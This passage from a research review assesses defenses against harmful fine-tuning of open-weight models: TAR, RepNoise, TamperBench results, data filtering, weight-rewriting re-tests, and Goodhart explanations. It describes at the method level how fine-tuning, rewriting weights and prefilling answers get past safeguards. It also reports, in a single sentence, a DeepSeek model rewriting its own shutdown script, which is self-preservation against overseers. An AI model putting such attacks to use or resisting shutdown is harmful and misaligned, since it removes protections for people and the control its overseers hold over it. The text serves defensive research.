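The second TAR model kept about 84% of the undefended model's MMLU score but only 6% of its GSM8K score. MMLU only requires a model to give the right letter the highest probability, while GSM8K requires it to write out a solution, and the TAR model often produced nonsense. These figures favor TAR because the researchers ran each test with and without the start marker and reported the better result. With the marker, the second model's GSM8K score was 0.1%.

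This also weakens the TAR paper's evidence that the defended model could still learn economics. The economics score came from multiple-choice questions too, so it doesn't show that the model could write a useful answer about economics.

Fixing the data contamination made the second TAR model better at withholding hazardous biology, but the model also lost much of its ability to discuss harmless biology. The researchers had GPT-4o write 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that they were harmless. The second model often answered with strings of unrelated words and computer code. The researchers measured the answers' fluency by their perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. The average was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second. With the start marker, the second model's average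 was 91.6.

Both TAR models also fulfilled more harmful requests of other kinds than the undefended model did. The second model fulfilled 18.8% of the requests in HEx-PHI, more than four times the undefended model's rate. A developer who looked only at WMDP would have judged this model safer. The researchers suggest that TAR's training may have undone some of the model's original refusal training, as ordinary fine-tuning can.

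### What both sides acknowledge

In the current version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues describe the data contamination and the shuffling bug, and credit the re-tests with finding that TAR's resistance varied at 1,000 steps. They now run each attack with three seeds and report the average. The 1,000-step re-tests don't directly refute their narrower claim that TAR resists hundreds of steps, but in the paper's own results, four of the 26 biosecurity attacks raised the average score to 60% or more even at 500 steps. Two of these were the gentle attacks, and the other two used LoRA.

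The re-tests also have limits, since they cover only two defenses, on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Qi and colleagues say only that other defenses might have similar problems, and they present the work mainly as evidence that durability is hard to measure. They credit both defenses as early progress and say later versions might be more durable.

They also accept that such a defense may still make attacks harder on average in some cases, even if it doesn't stop the best one. They didn't try to measure that benefit. TAR made some of the original attacks less reliable, so an attacker might have to search for one that works or repeat the same one several times.

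That extra effort may not be needed for long, because once someone finds a reliable attack, others can copy it. The steadier attack on TAR used about as much computing power as the one it replaced. Even an inexperienced attacker might have little trouble, since the standard training library worked better against both defenses than their original test code did.

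## Do the defenses published since then hold up better?

The newer defenses mostly don't hold up better, at least when the goal is to keep a model refusing. In the two largest comparisons, both from 2026, harmful fine-tuning still overcame nearly every defense tested. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to work for longer, but it does little for refusals, and a re-test from October 2026 casts doubt on how much of its advantage is real.

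### Two strategies and four designs

An attacker needs a model that is harmful and still works. A defense can therefore try to block the harmful learning, or let it happen but make the model collapse as a result. Zloczower and colleagues call these strategies anchoring and self-destruction, and of the fifteen defenses they survey, twelve use anchoring and three use self-destruction. They also sort the defenses' training objectives into four templates, each of which protects against a limited kind of attacker.

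| Template | What the training does | Examples | Attacker it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Keeps the model safe under the worst small change to its weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA, LoX | Stays close to the released model |
| Information removal | Scrambles the model's activations on harmful text | RepNoise | Can't rebuild what the defense scrambled |
| Simulated attack | Attacks a copy of the model and penalizes a bad outcome | Booster, TAR, CTRAP | Trains in much the same way as the short simulation |
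| Coupling | Ties progress on harmful data to a loss of general ability | SEAM, SDD | Leaves that tie intact while training |

A simulated attack can serve either strategy. If $\theta'$ stands for the weights after the simulation, the defender minimizes

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$$

where $R$ is a penalty on the attacked copy. In TAR the penalty is high when the copy has recovered the hazardous knowledge. In CTRAP it is high when the copy still works, because CTRAP trains the attacked copy to answer ordinary prompts with a fixed error token.

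Booster shows how little of an attack such a simulation may cover. It takes a single step of length $\alpha$ in the direction that most reduces the harmful loss $L_h$, and penalizes the reduction:

$$L_h(\theta) - L_h\!\left(\theta - \alpha \frac{\nabla L_h}{\|\nabla L_h\|}\right) \approx \alpha\,\|\nabla L_h(\theta)\|$$

Minimizing this penalty moves the weights toward a region where the harmful loss is nearly flat, so the attacker's first step achieves little. The loss may still be steep a few steps away.

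SEAM, a coupling defense, trains the gradients for harmful and benign data to point in opposite directions. After one harmful step of size $\eta$, the loss on benign tasks is roughly

$$L_c(\theta - \eta\nabla L_h) \approx L_c(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_c \cdot \nabla L_h$$

If the gradients oppose each other, their product is negative and the benign loss goes up, so the model becomes less useful as it becomes more harmful. This too describes the situation near the released weights. Both gradients change during training, and nothing keeps them opposed once the attacker controls it. SDD creates its coupling through data, by training the model to answer harmful prompts with good but unrelated text, so that later harmful training should damage its ability to follow instructions.

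### Continuing the attack

Zloczower and colleagues then tested six defenses against an attacker who keeps training the model: Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, VAA and SAM-unlearning. VAA finds the safety examples that a model forgets most easily under harmful training and gives them more weight. SAM-unlearning uses sharpness-aware training to make suppressed behavior harder to relearn. The researchers applied each defense to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). They then fine-tuned each defended model on three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, at each of three learning rates, which set the size of the updates. They didn't adapt the attack to any of the defenses.

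In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average (range 0.022 to 0.520). The paper concludes that most current defenses delay malicious fine-tuning instead of preventing it. The delay seems short, since in most runs the score rose over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

A rise in every run is a fairly low bar, because even a tiny increase counts. Comparing the defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so three passes through the data had removed the defenses' effect on that model.

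The table shows four of the other combinations, which ended differently, all at the highest learning rate. Ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
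| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the Llama-2 model more capable as well as more harmful. CTRAP is designed to make a model collapse under harmful training, yet Zephyr with CTRAP lost only about 7 points of ability while becoming very harmful. The clearest collapse in the table was Qwen3 with VAA, which fell to roughly the level of guessing, although VAA belongs to the anchoring group and was not designed to cause collapse.

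VAA on Zephyr is the only real exception. Its StrongREJECT score stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the defense lowered Zephyr's ability score by more than a third before the attack began, from 0.664 to 0.425. A model weakened that much may get a low StrongREJECT score because it can't write a useful answer to anything, and the experiment can't fully separate that explanation from real resistance. The researchers acknowledge that it also doesn't show what a longer attack would do.

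The experiment has other limits. Each run used one random seed, which matters because TAR's results varied so much between seeds. All the attacks used the same dataset and training objective. The researchers built the defended models themselves, and for SAM-unlearning they changed the task from suppressing hazardous knowledge to preserving refusals, so its results may not reflect the original method. They also used the same ability questions to choose settings for some defenses and to report results. None of the six defenses comes from the information-removal group, so the re-tests of RepNoise remain the main evidence on that group.

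### Trying more kinds of attack

Hossain and colleagues varied the type of attack instead of its length. TamperBench, presented at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026, covers nine attacks: two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, six kinds of harmful fine-tuning and one that changes the model's internal activations. They searched for the strongest version of each attack on each model and found that all 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74.

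The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning did similar damage, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.84. The most effective kind borrows from jailbreak prompts and gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. A defense that stops only one kind therefore leaves the attacker with several others that work nearly as well. The attack on activations was much milder on models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

Ordinary post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, made no consistent difference. The post-trained 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base model. Among Llama-3 models, the post-trained versions scored higher than the base models, apparently because they wrote better answers to harmful requests once they stopped refusing. Size didn't help either. In a smaller set of tests, harmful fine-tuning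 brought a 70-billion-weight Llama model to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3 released by the defenses' own developers. Of these, TAR lowered the worst case the most, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Many MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 0.18 isn't far above guessing. As with VAA on Zephyr, some of the apparent safety may come from the model being less capable.

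The researchers also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3 8B, and Qwen3 8B.

| Defense | Result |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model, on instruction-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen3 |
| TAR | Average lowered from 0.85 to 0.79 on instruction-tuned Llama-3, with no effect on the other two models |
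| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Average still at least 0.70 on the Llama models, while MMLU-Pro fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |

CTRL and T-Vaccine left the Llama models scoring no better than guessing on MMLU-Pro, and attackers could still get harmful answers from them. The rebuilt defenses used the settings from their original papers, which may not suit every model. However, the two defenses that Hossain and colleagues tuned still failed against a full-strength attack.

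TamperBench tests only whether models keep refusing, so it doesn't measure how well a defense removes knowledge, and most of its models have 8 billion weights or fewer. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning remain brittle against tampering that involves no training.

### Defenses from the second half of 2026

Some of the newest papers report failures in the defenses they propose. *HARC* (2026) proposes a defense that links a model's internal signals for recognizing harm and for refusing. When its developers fine-tuned a defended Llama-3.1 model on harmful examples, the protection was gone after about 160 examples, much as with ordinary safety training. A model defended with circuit breakers, which divert the activations that harmful text produces, stayed protected for about 400. The paper attributes the difference to HARC changing only a small part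 of the model's internal activity, which preserves the model's abilities and avoids needless refusals but gives an attacker less to undo. If that is right, developers may have to choose between a defense that does little damage to the model and one that is hard to remove.

*INSEP* (2026), which is mainly about a different kind of tampering, compared several defenses on a small Llama model with three random seeds. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, every defense, including Booster, was within 0.07 of the undefended model on the paper's harm score. Under the worst attack of the kind of tampering it focuses on, the same defenses' scores spanned a range of 0.83. *INSEP* leaves harmful fine-tuning out of its main evaluation on the grounds that it doesn't distinguish between defenses, and warns that a defense that passes its tests may still fail against fine-tuning. This choice makes sense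 for ranking defenses, but a benchmark that omits an attack every defense fails will make defenses look stronger than they are to readers who see only the scores.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports a much better result. In six settings, harmful fine-tuning did not raise the attack success rate. The defense gates the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to change the weights. Its developers set the gate strictly enough to block all the harmful reference data they had, and the result applies under that condition. This is good evidence that blocking the updates blocks the attack. It is less clear how well the defense would work against harmful data that the gate failed to recognize, or against an attacker who rewrote the training code to remove the gate.

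### Claimed and confirmed resistance

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack these defenses, the best confirmed resistance that Casper and colleagues know of is only several hundred steps.

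The gap is real but a little smaller than it sounds, because a step usually processes several examples. If each step used ten examples, resistance to 5,000 examples would mean resistance to 500 steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger. The unit makes no difference for TAR, which was originally reported to resist 5,000 steps but failed re-tests at 1,000 steps.

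Both numbers depend on the attack as well as the defense. An attack with better data or a steadier schedule needs fewer steps, so "several hundred" applies only to the attacks people have tried so far. For some methods that suppress knowledge, the limit may be much lower. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke state-of-the-art methods. Casper and colleagues add that techniques which do withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to make a model lose much of its knowledge and fluency. TAR and VAA both fit that description.

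### Keeping the knowledge out

All of these defenses try to control something the model has already learned. The alternative is to keep it from learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. The more thorough of their two filters dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of keywords, about 8% of the documents used for the main training. The other filter was less strict in the final stage of training, where a small classifier checked flagged documents and restored some of the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

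The standard WMDP test measured the effect poorly, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its biosecurity questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version of the test, which scores each answer separately so that the model can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities did not appear to suffer.

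The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, in four attacks, two that changed all the weights and two that used LoRA. The filtered models resisted throughout, and according to the paper, their resistance was more than ten times that of the best defenses applied after training. Attacks on the models' activations were more effective on the multiple-choice questions, but not on the version without visible options, so the models may have become better at guessing without learning any biology.

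The most informative test was fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid circuit breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Harmless data had likewise brought back abilities that RepNoise and TAR were supposed to suppress. The filtered models' result is what one would expect if they had never learned the material, in which case anyone who wanted them to know it would have to supply it.

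Supplying the missing information may be easy, though. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as a normal model could be expected to. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly says that unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model's weights, may not be enough if the model learns well from its prompt.

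Filtering also has a narrower purpose than refusal training. It seems to work for precise technical knowledge that appears in a small part of the data, but it doesn't reliably work for tendencies such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anything. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content were not consistently harder to attack than unfiltered ones. Even for knowledge, the result may depend on how the filtering is done. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. They add that developers seldom publish enough about their filters for anyone to work out why the results differ.

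O'Brien and colleagues are frank about the size of their attack, whose runs took about 17 hours on two data-center processors. An attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. The researchers think good training data may be the main obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That is plausible for specialized material, but nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be. The researchers' models also lacked instruction tuning and were far behind the best of their size, because training stopped once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP's biosecurity questions.

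### A re-test of the filtered models

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on two of the models that O'Brien's team had released, one filtered and one not. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise. The paper builds on the point, illustrated earlier with the two tiny models, that models with identical outputs can respond very differently to fine-tuning.

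This limits any guarantee based only on what a model knows. Let $\tau(\theta)$ be the number of steps that a given attack needs to recover a capability, and let $B$ be a guaranteed minimum that depends only on the information in the model. Then

$$B \le \min_{\theta' \sim \theta} \tau(\theta')$$

where $\theta' \sim \theta$ means that the two sets of weights compute the same outputs. The guarantee can be no better than the fastest recovery among all these equivalent versions. The paper also constructs an artificial model that contains no information about a task, by its measure, and still learns the task in one step.

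To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers rewrote the weights of both released models without changing what the models do. This rewriting takes almost no compute. They then fine-tuned the original and rewritten versions for 293 steps, with three random seeds.

| Model | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on held-out examples | Steps to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
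| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

With the original weights, filtering seemed to help. After the weights were rewritten, the filtered model learned the training examples as well as the unfiltered one. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in a different way made it slower to attack than the original filtered model, although this removed none of its knowledge.

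This is a serious problem for any score that counts the steps an attack needs. A developer could raise such a score just by rewriting the weights, as with the measured width of a safety basin, and an attacker could rewrite them again before starting.

The paper goes further and claims that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account, but the evidence for this is weaker. On held-out examples, which test more than memorization, the rewritten filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, though with three seeds that difference could be chance. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. The re-test also doesn't address the finding that unrelated text doesn't restore the knowledge, which is the best reason to think that filtering does something other defenses don't.

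### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Filtering does not stop a model from learning the missing material later. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes a defense meant to keep a released model from acquiring a chosen capability, even from new, harmless-looking data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried combining filtering with active suppression. They trained small models on text with much of the medical content removed, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. At regular intervals during training, they also updated the models to make them worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

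They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. The figures are in millions of tokens.

| Model size | Filtering documents | Filtering individual tokens | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
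| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression made the attack take about 20 times as long as filtering alone did, with almost no loss of performance on general text. The advantage also grew with model size, but Glarou and Jaggi changed the suppression strength for the largest model and trained each model only once.

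Every method failed quickly in absolute terms. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the tokens used in pretraining. The 0.10 million for filtering alone is far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different tests for when a defense had failed. A model can probably get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, well before it can answer hard questions about the subject. The number of tokens a model withstands therefore means little unless the test for failure is also given.

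A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi suggests that developers who choose between models using a score computed before release can end up with the one that is easier to restore. Training software keeps a running record of past gradients and uses it to plan each update. The experiment compared letting ordinary training and suppression share one record with giving each its own. On a model with 224 million weights, sharing made the suppression look about three times as strong at the end of training, raising the loss on medical text by 25.2, compared with 8.1 for separate records. But nearly all of the extra loss vanished in the first few steps of an attack. The model with the shared record took 2.5 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone, while the model with separate records took 3.4 times as much. This comparison used one attack seed.

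## Is this Goodhart's law or only weak testing?

Some of the failures are Goodhart effects, but weak tests, bugs and narrow claims explain more of them. A Goodhart effect requires a score that tracked durability until someone optimized it, and nobody has shown that most of these scores ever tracked durability. Nearly all the evidence comes from academic defenses, and there is little sign that the companies releasing open-weight models train them to score well on durability.

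### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a researcher computes a robustness metric for many models, then measures each model's durability with strong attacks not used in the metric. The two explanations predict different results for ordinary models, those that nobody trained or chose for their score.

| Explanation | Ordinary models | Models trained for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | Score and durability clearly correlate | Correlation is weak, absent or negative |
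| Weak testing | Little or no correlation | Little or no correlation |

Breaking TAR and RepNoise couldn't show whether the problem was Goodhart's law or weak testing, because either one could make a defense score well and then fail a re-test. Telling them apart requires measuring ordinary models too.

Comparing correlations within each group can still miss a Goodhart effect. Training might add the same bonus to every score. The higher-scoring trained models would then still be the more durable ones, but all of them would be less durable than their scores suggested. A regression over both groups would catch this:

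$$D = a + bM + cT$$

Here $D$ is durability, $M$ is the score, and $T$ is 1 for models trained for the score and 0 for ordinary ones. A positive $b$ with a negative $c$ would mean that the score helps predict durability but overstates it for models trained to raise the score. If the test was only weak, $b$ should be close to zero.

This would take more models than anyone has used so far. A researcher needs about 29 ordinary models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual significance level, and about 10 even if the true correlation is 0.8. In the check on VISAGE, researchers fine-tuned two models.

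A bigger difficulty is that ordinary models hardly differ in durability. Hossain and colleagues found that every undefended model with 7 or 8 billion weights in TamperBench had a worst-case StrongREJECT score between 0.86 and 0.90, which leaves little difference for a metric to predict. Adding smaller models widens the range, but not because they resist attacks better. A base Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-weight version. After the attacks, the two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of requests), and the small model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. In such a sample, a metric that only reflected model size could appear to predict durability. Measuring how much training an attack needs, instead of how harmful the model ends up, might reveal more real variation.

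The tests of durability are also imprecise. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, changes in the StrongREJECT score had rank correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with changes on three other safety tests. If two tests measure the same thing equally well and correlate at 0.6, a perfect measure would correlate with either of them at $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$. A modest correlation among ordinary models would therefore not prove that a metric was bad.

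### Tuning a defense against a weakened attack

The published experiment that comes closest to a test is by Hossain and colleagues, who tuned defenses against a weakened attack. Because several defenses in their benchmark were designed for weaker attackers, they built a milder LoRA attack, with less training and only a small share of harmful examples. They applied Booster and a simplified TAR, which simulates one attack step instead of 64, to three models with 8 billion weights: base Llama-3, instruction-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen3.

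The experiment had three steps:

1. Search for the strongest version of the weakened attack on each undefended model.
2. Try about 30 combinations of defense settings against that one attack, and keep the combination with the lowest StrongREJECT score afterward.
3. Search again for the strongest weakened attack and the strongest full attack, this time on the defended models.

In this setup, the result of the weakened attack corresponds to the pre-release score, and resistance to the full attack is the goal. The paper highlights three improvements in the score.

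| Defense and model | StrongREJECT after weakened attack, default → tuned settings |
|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3 | 0.56 → 0.07 |
| Booster on base Llama-3 | 0.56 → 0.41 |
| Simplified TAR on instruction-tuned Llama-3 | 0.39 → 0.22 |

The paper compares default with tuned settings throughout, so the first number in each row appears to be for the defense with its default settings, not for the undefended model. Under the full attack, every model scored at least 0.82 with either default or tuned settings.

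The improvement on the weakened attack was real. The third step let the attacker search again, so tuned Booster must have resisted more than the single attack used to tune it. The tuned defenses also didn't get their scores by ruining the models. In five of the six combinations, tuning reduced the defense's harm to general ability. Booster with default settings lowered instruction-tuned Llama-3's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points, while tuned Booster lowered it by 8.

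Durability, however, barely changed. On Qwen3, the pre-release score improved by 0.49, but harmfulness under the full attack was at least 0.82 both before and after tuning. Harmfulness can't exceed 1, so it changed by at most 0.18. Elsewhere in the benchmark, the same model with no defense reached 0.81 under harmful LoRA fine-tuning, so even the tuned defense seems to have done almost nothing against a full-strength attacker.

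The score rose while performance on the goal barely changed. Maier and colleagues use the term "strong Goodhart" for cases where performance on the goal gets worse, which did not happen here but which they consider the plausible default under strong optimization. The experiment could hardly have detected such a decline, because the models were close to the bottom of the scale before tuning. Trying 30 combinations of settings is also fairly gentle optimization compared with training a model directly on the score.

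It is less clear that the score ever tracked durability. With default settings, the three combinations in the table already scored between 0.39 and 0.56 on the weakened attack, yet the full attack broke all of them. This is only slight evidence of weak testing, because there are just three cases and they differ in both model and defense.

Each combination of settings tried in the second step already has a score on the weakened attack, so the researchers would only need to run one fixed full-strength attack on all 30 versions of a model to see how durability changes as that score improves. If durability rose at first and then leveled off or fell, that would be a Goodhart effect. If it never rose, the weakened attack was a poor test from the start. If all 30 versions failed completely, the researchers could compare how long each took to fail.

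### Which failures are Goodhart effects?

If a case counts as a Goodhart effect only when there is evidence of the mechanism, the failures sort roughly as follows.

| Case | Best explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early TAR training raised the attacker's loss only in the first steps | Causal Goodhart | Plots of the loss at each step |
| Suppressing knowledge with a shared gradient record looked stronger but was easier to undo | Causal Goodhart, if a developer chose by that score | The extra loss vanished early in the attack |
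| RepNoise's best result followed a search over 630 combinations of settings | Probably regressional Goodhart | Two other seeds did far worse |
| TAR failed against a steadier training schedule | Adversarial Goodhart, loosely | All the simulated attacks started abruptly |
| TAR's test attacks reused data orders from its training | Bug | A library overrode the seeds |
| The first TAR model revealed suppressed knowledge in a chat | Bug | Contaminated training data |
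| RepNoise withstood attacks that its authors ran without shuffling | Too few runs and weak attack code | Repeated runs and standard code broke it |
| VISAGE ranked two fine-tuned models correctly | Untested metric | No larger comparison exists |
| Recovery training gave way to harmful fine-tuning | Narrow protection, honestly reported | The original paper includes the failures |
| Booster, T-Vaccine and SDD failed in TamperBench | Mostly a narrow threat model | They worked against milder attacks |

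The early version of TAR is the clearest Goodhart effect, because the plots show it happening during training. The steadier schedule is a more mixed case. TAR's training did favor resistance to abrupt attacks, but a developer who had tested a gentler attack from the start would have found the weakness without needing to know about Goodhart's law.

The table omits extremal Goodhart because nobody has established that any of these metrics tracks durability among ordinary models.

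The last row of the table is based on checks that Hossain and colleagues ran on their rebuilt defenses before the main benchmark. With Booster, a Llama-2 model's harmfulness after a mild attack was 0.03 instead of 0.18. T-Vaccine kept harmful answers to 7% when only a small part of the training data was harmful, which was better than the 15% in its own paper. SDD protected a model against a very small harmful dataset. These defenses worked roughly as designed in the checks, and the main benchmark then tested them against a much stronger attacker.

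CRL is an even clearer case. Its developers intended it to resist adversarial prompts and attacks on a model's internal representations, and the rebuilt version lowered the success rate of one automated prompt attack from 15% to 5%. Its failure against harmful fine-tuning is little evidence of a Goodhart effect, since it was never meant to resist fine-tuning. RSN-Tune doesn't fit any of these explanations and looks like an ordinary failure to reproduce a result. It was supposed to preserve safety during harmless fine-tuning, but neither the rebuilt version nor the original code produced a measurable benefit.

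### The case for limited protection

A defense developer could reasonably object that full durability is the wrong standard. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical defenses can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. A defense that stops weak attacks then has some value, if it is labeled as such. Tuned Booster might help a company whose fine-tuning data contains a few harmful examples that nobody noticed, but it wouldn't help against someone who collected such examples on purpose.

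TAR also retained some protection. After malicious attacks in TamperBench, the publicly released TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model and between about 9% and 13% for the four other defended models. A second automated grader gave the TAR model an average harmfulness score of 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. These averages overstate TAR's protection, though, because the model had lost much of its general ability and the most effective attack still worked well.

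The value of a partial defense depends on the cost of each attempt. If one attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker who keeps trying until one succeeds spends $c/p$ on average. If each attempt costs \$30, a defense that lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30% raises the average cost from \$30 to \$100. The example is invented, but the scale is realistic, since Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

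The objection therefore holds only when the claim is specific. Several defenses that later failed could fairly have been described as withstanding brief fine-tuning on mostly harmless data, but the term "tamper-resistant" suggests protection against a determined attacker.

### Do commercial developers optimize these scores?

Public documents suggest that developers of open-weight models mostly don't optimize for tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organization, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. No developer mentioned training for tamper resistance. Six mentioned curating data for safety, some in no more than three sentences. The researchers knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing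 it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They caution that developers may have used techniques they didn't report, and the sample stops in October 2025.

By mid-2026, gpt-oss was no longer the only open-weight model whose developer had tested harmful fine-tuning before release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by Thinking Machines in July 2026, describes how the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests before deciding to release the models. The company tested what those versions could do in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and found no help for attackers beyond what existing open-weight models already offered.

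Neither company was measuring durability. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared the result with other models. Even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" capability level in both areas. Such a test measures what a model can do, on the assumption that its refusals will be removed. Thinking Machines says outright that refusal can't count as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release. The UK AI Security Institute also favors worst-case capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning. Training deeper refusals or a wider basin would not directly improve a model's result on these tests.

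A developer could still get a misleading result from a capability test, because the model looks safer if the developer makes only a half-hearted attempt to make it dangerous. This gives the developer a reason to attack weakly. Comparing the model with existing ones can also mislead, because each release can raise the baseline for the next, and a series of models that each add little risk could together add a good deal.

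On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy, which requires separate approvals for hosted service and open-weight release (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Every model meant for open release must be tested without the guardrails that protect the hosted service, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without those guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Neither article mentions tests of fine-tuned copies, which an attacker would use.

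Developers don't appear to commonly target depth either. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers supplied the opening of its answer.

The evidence of Goodhart effects in durability scores thus comes from academic defenses, not released products. None of these company documents describes training a commercial model to raise a depth score, a VISAGE score or its resistance to a fixed set of attacks. Commercial models do lose their refusals after release, and Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* counts hundreds of versions of gpt-oss from which users have stripped the safeguards. No durability score misled anyone in that case, because OpenAI had already tested what the model could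 do after malicious fine-tuning.

### What the incentives reward

Academic researchers have the most immediate reason to raise a durability score. The people who propose a defense usually also choose the attacks, the settings and the measure of success, and attacking their own method harder can only worsen the headline result. Hossain and colleagues found that the papers on four well-known defenses shared no standard evaluation, so readers could not easily compare them. Even a team acting in good faith will overstate durability if it stops looking for attacks once the numbers are good.

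Companies have only a weak incentive to build durable safeguards, as Casper and colleagues point out. They add that this research is high-risk with limited reward, since any safeguard will resist only some amount of tampering. Some major developers also make outside testing harder by not offering researchers consistent legal protection or by putting legal and technical obstacles in their way.

Liability could change this. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a developer may fall short of reasonable care, and so become open to liability, if malicious users can easily customize its model to cause critical harm. If courts came to agree, companies would want evidence that they had taken precautions, and a high score on an easy test would be the simplest evidence to produce. A rigorous test also carries legal risk, because a failed result is a record that the company knew about the weakness. Liability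 might therefore encourage companies to build better safeguards but discourage them from testing those safeguards rigorously.

Safety rules could create similar pressure. The Centre for Future Generations says release decisions rest solely on developers' judgment, with no shared standards. Casper and colleagues note that evaluations are becoming central to AI governance, and warn that without common tampering tests, developers may game evaluations with superficial safeguards. If a law required a tampering test but let each developer choose the attack, a good durability score against a weak attack would have direct commercial value.

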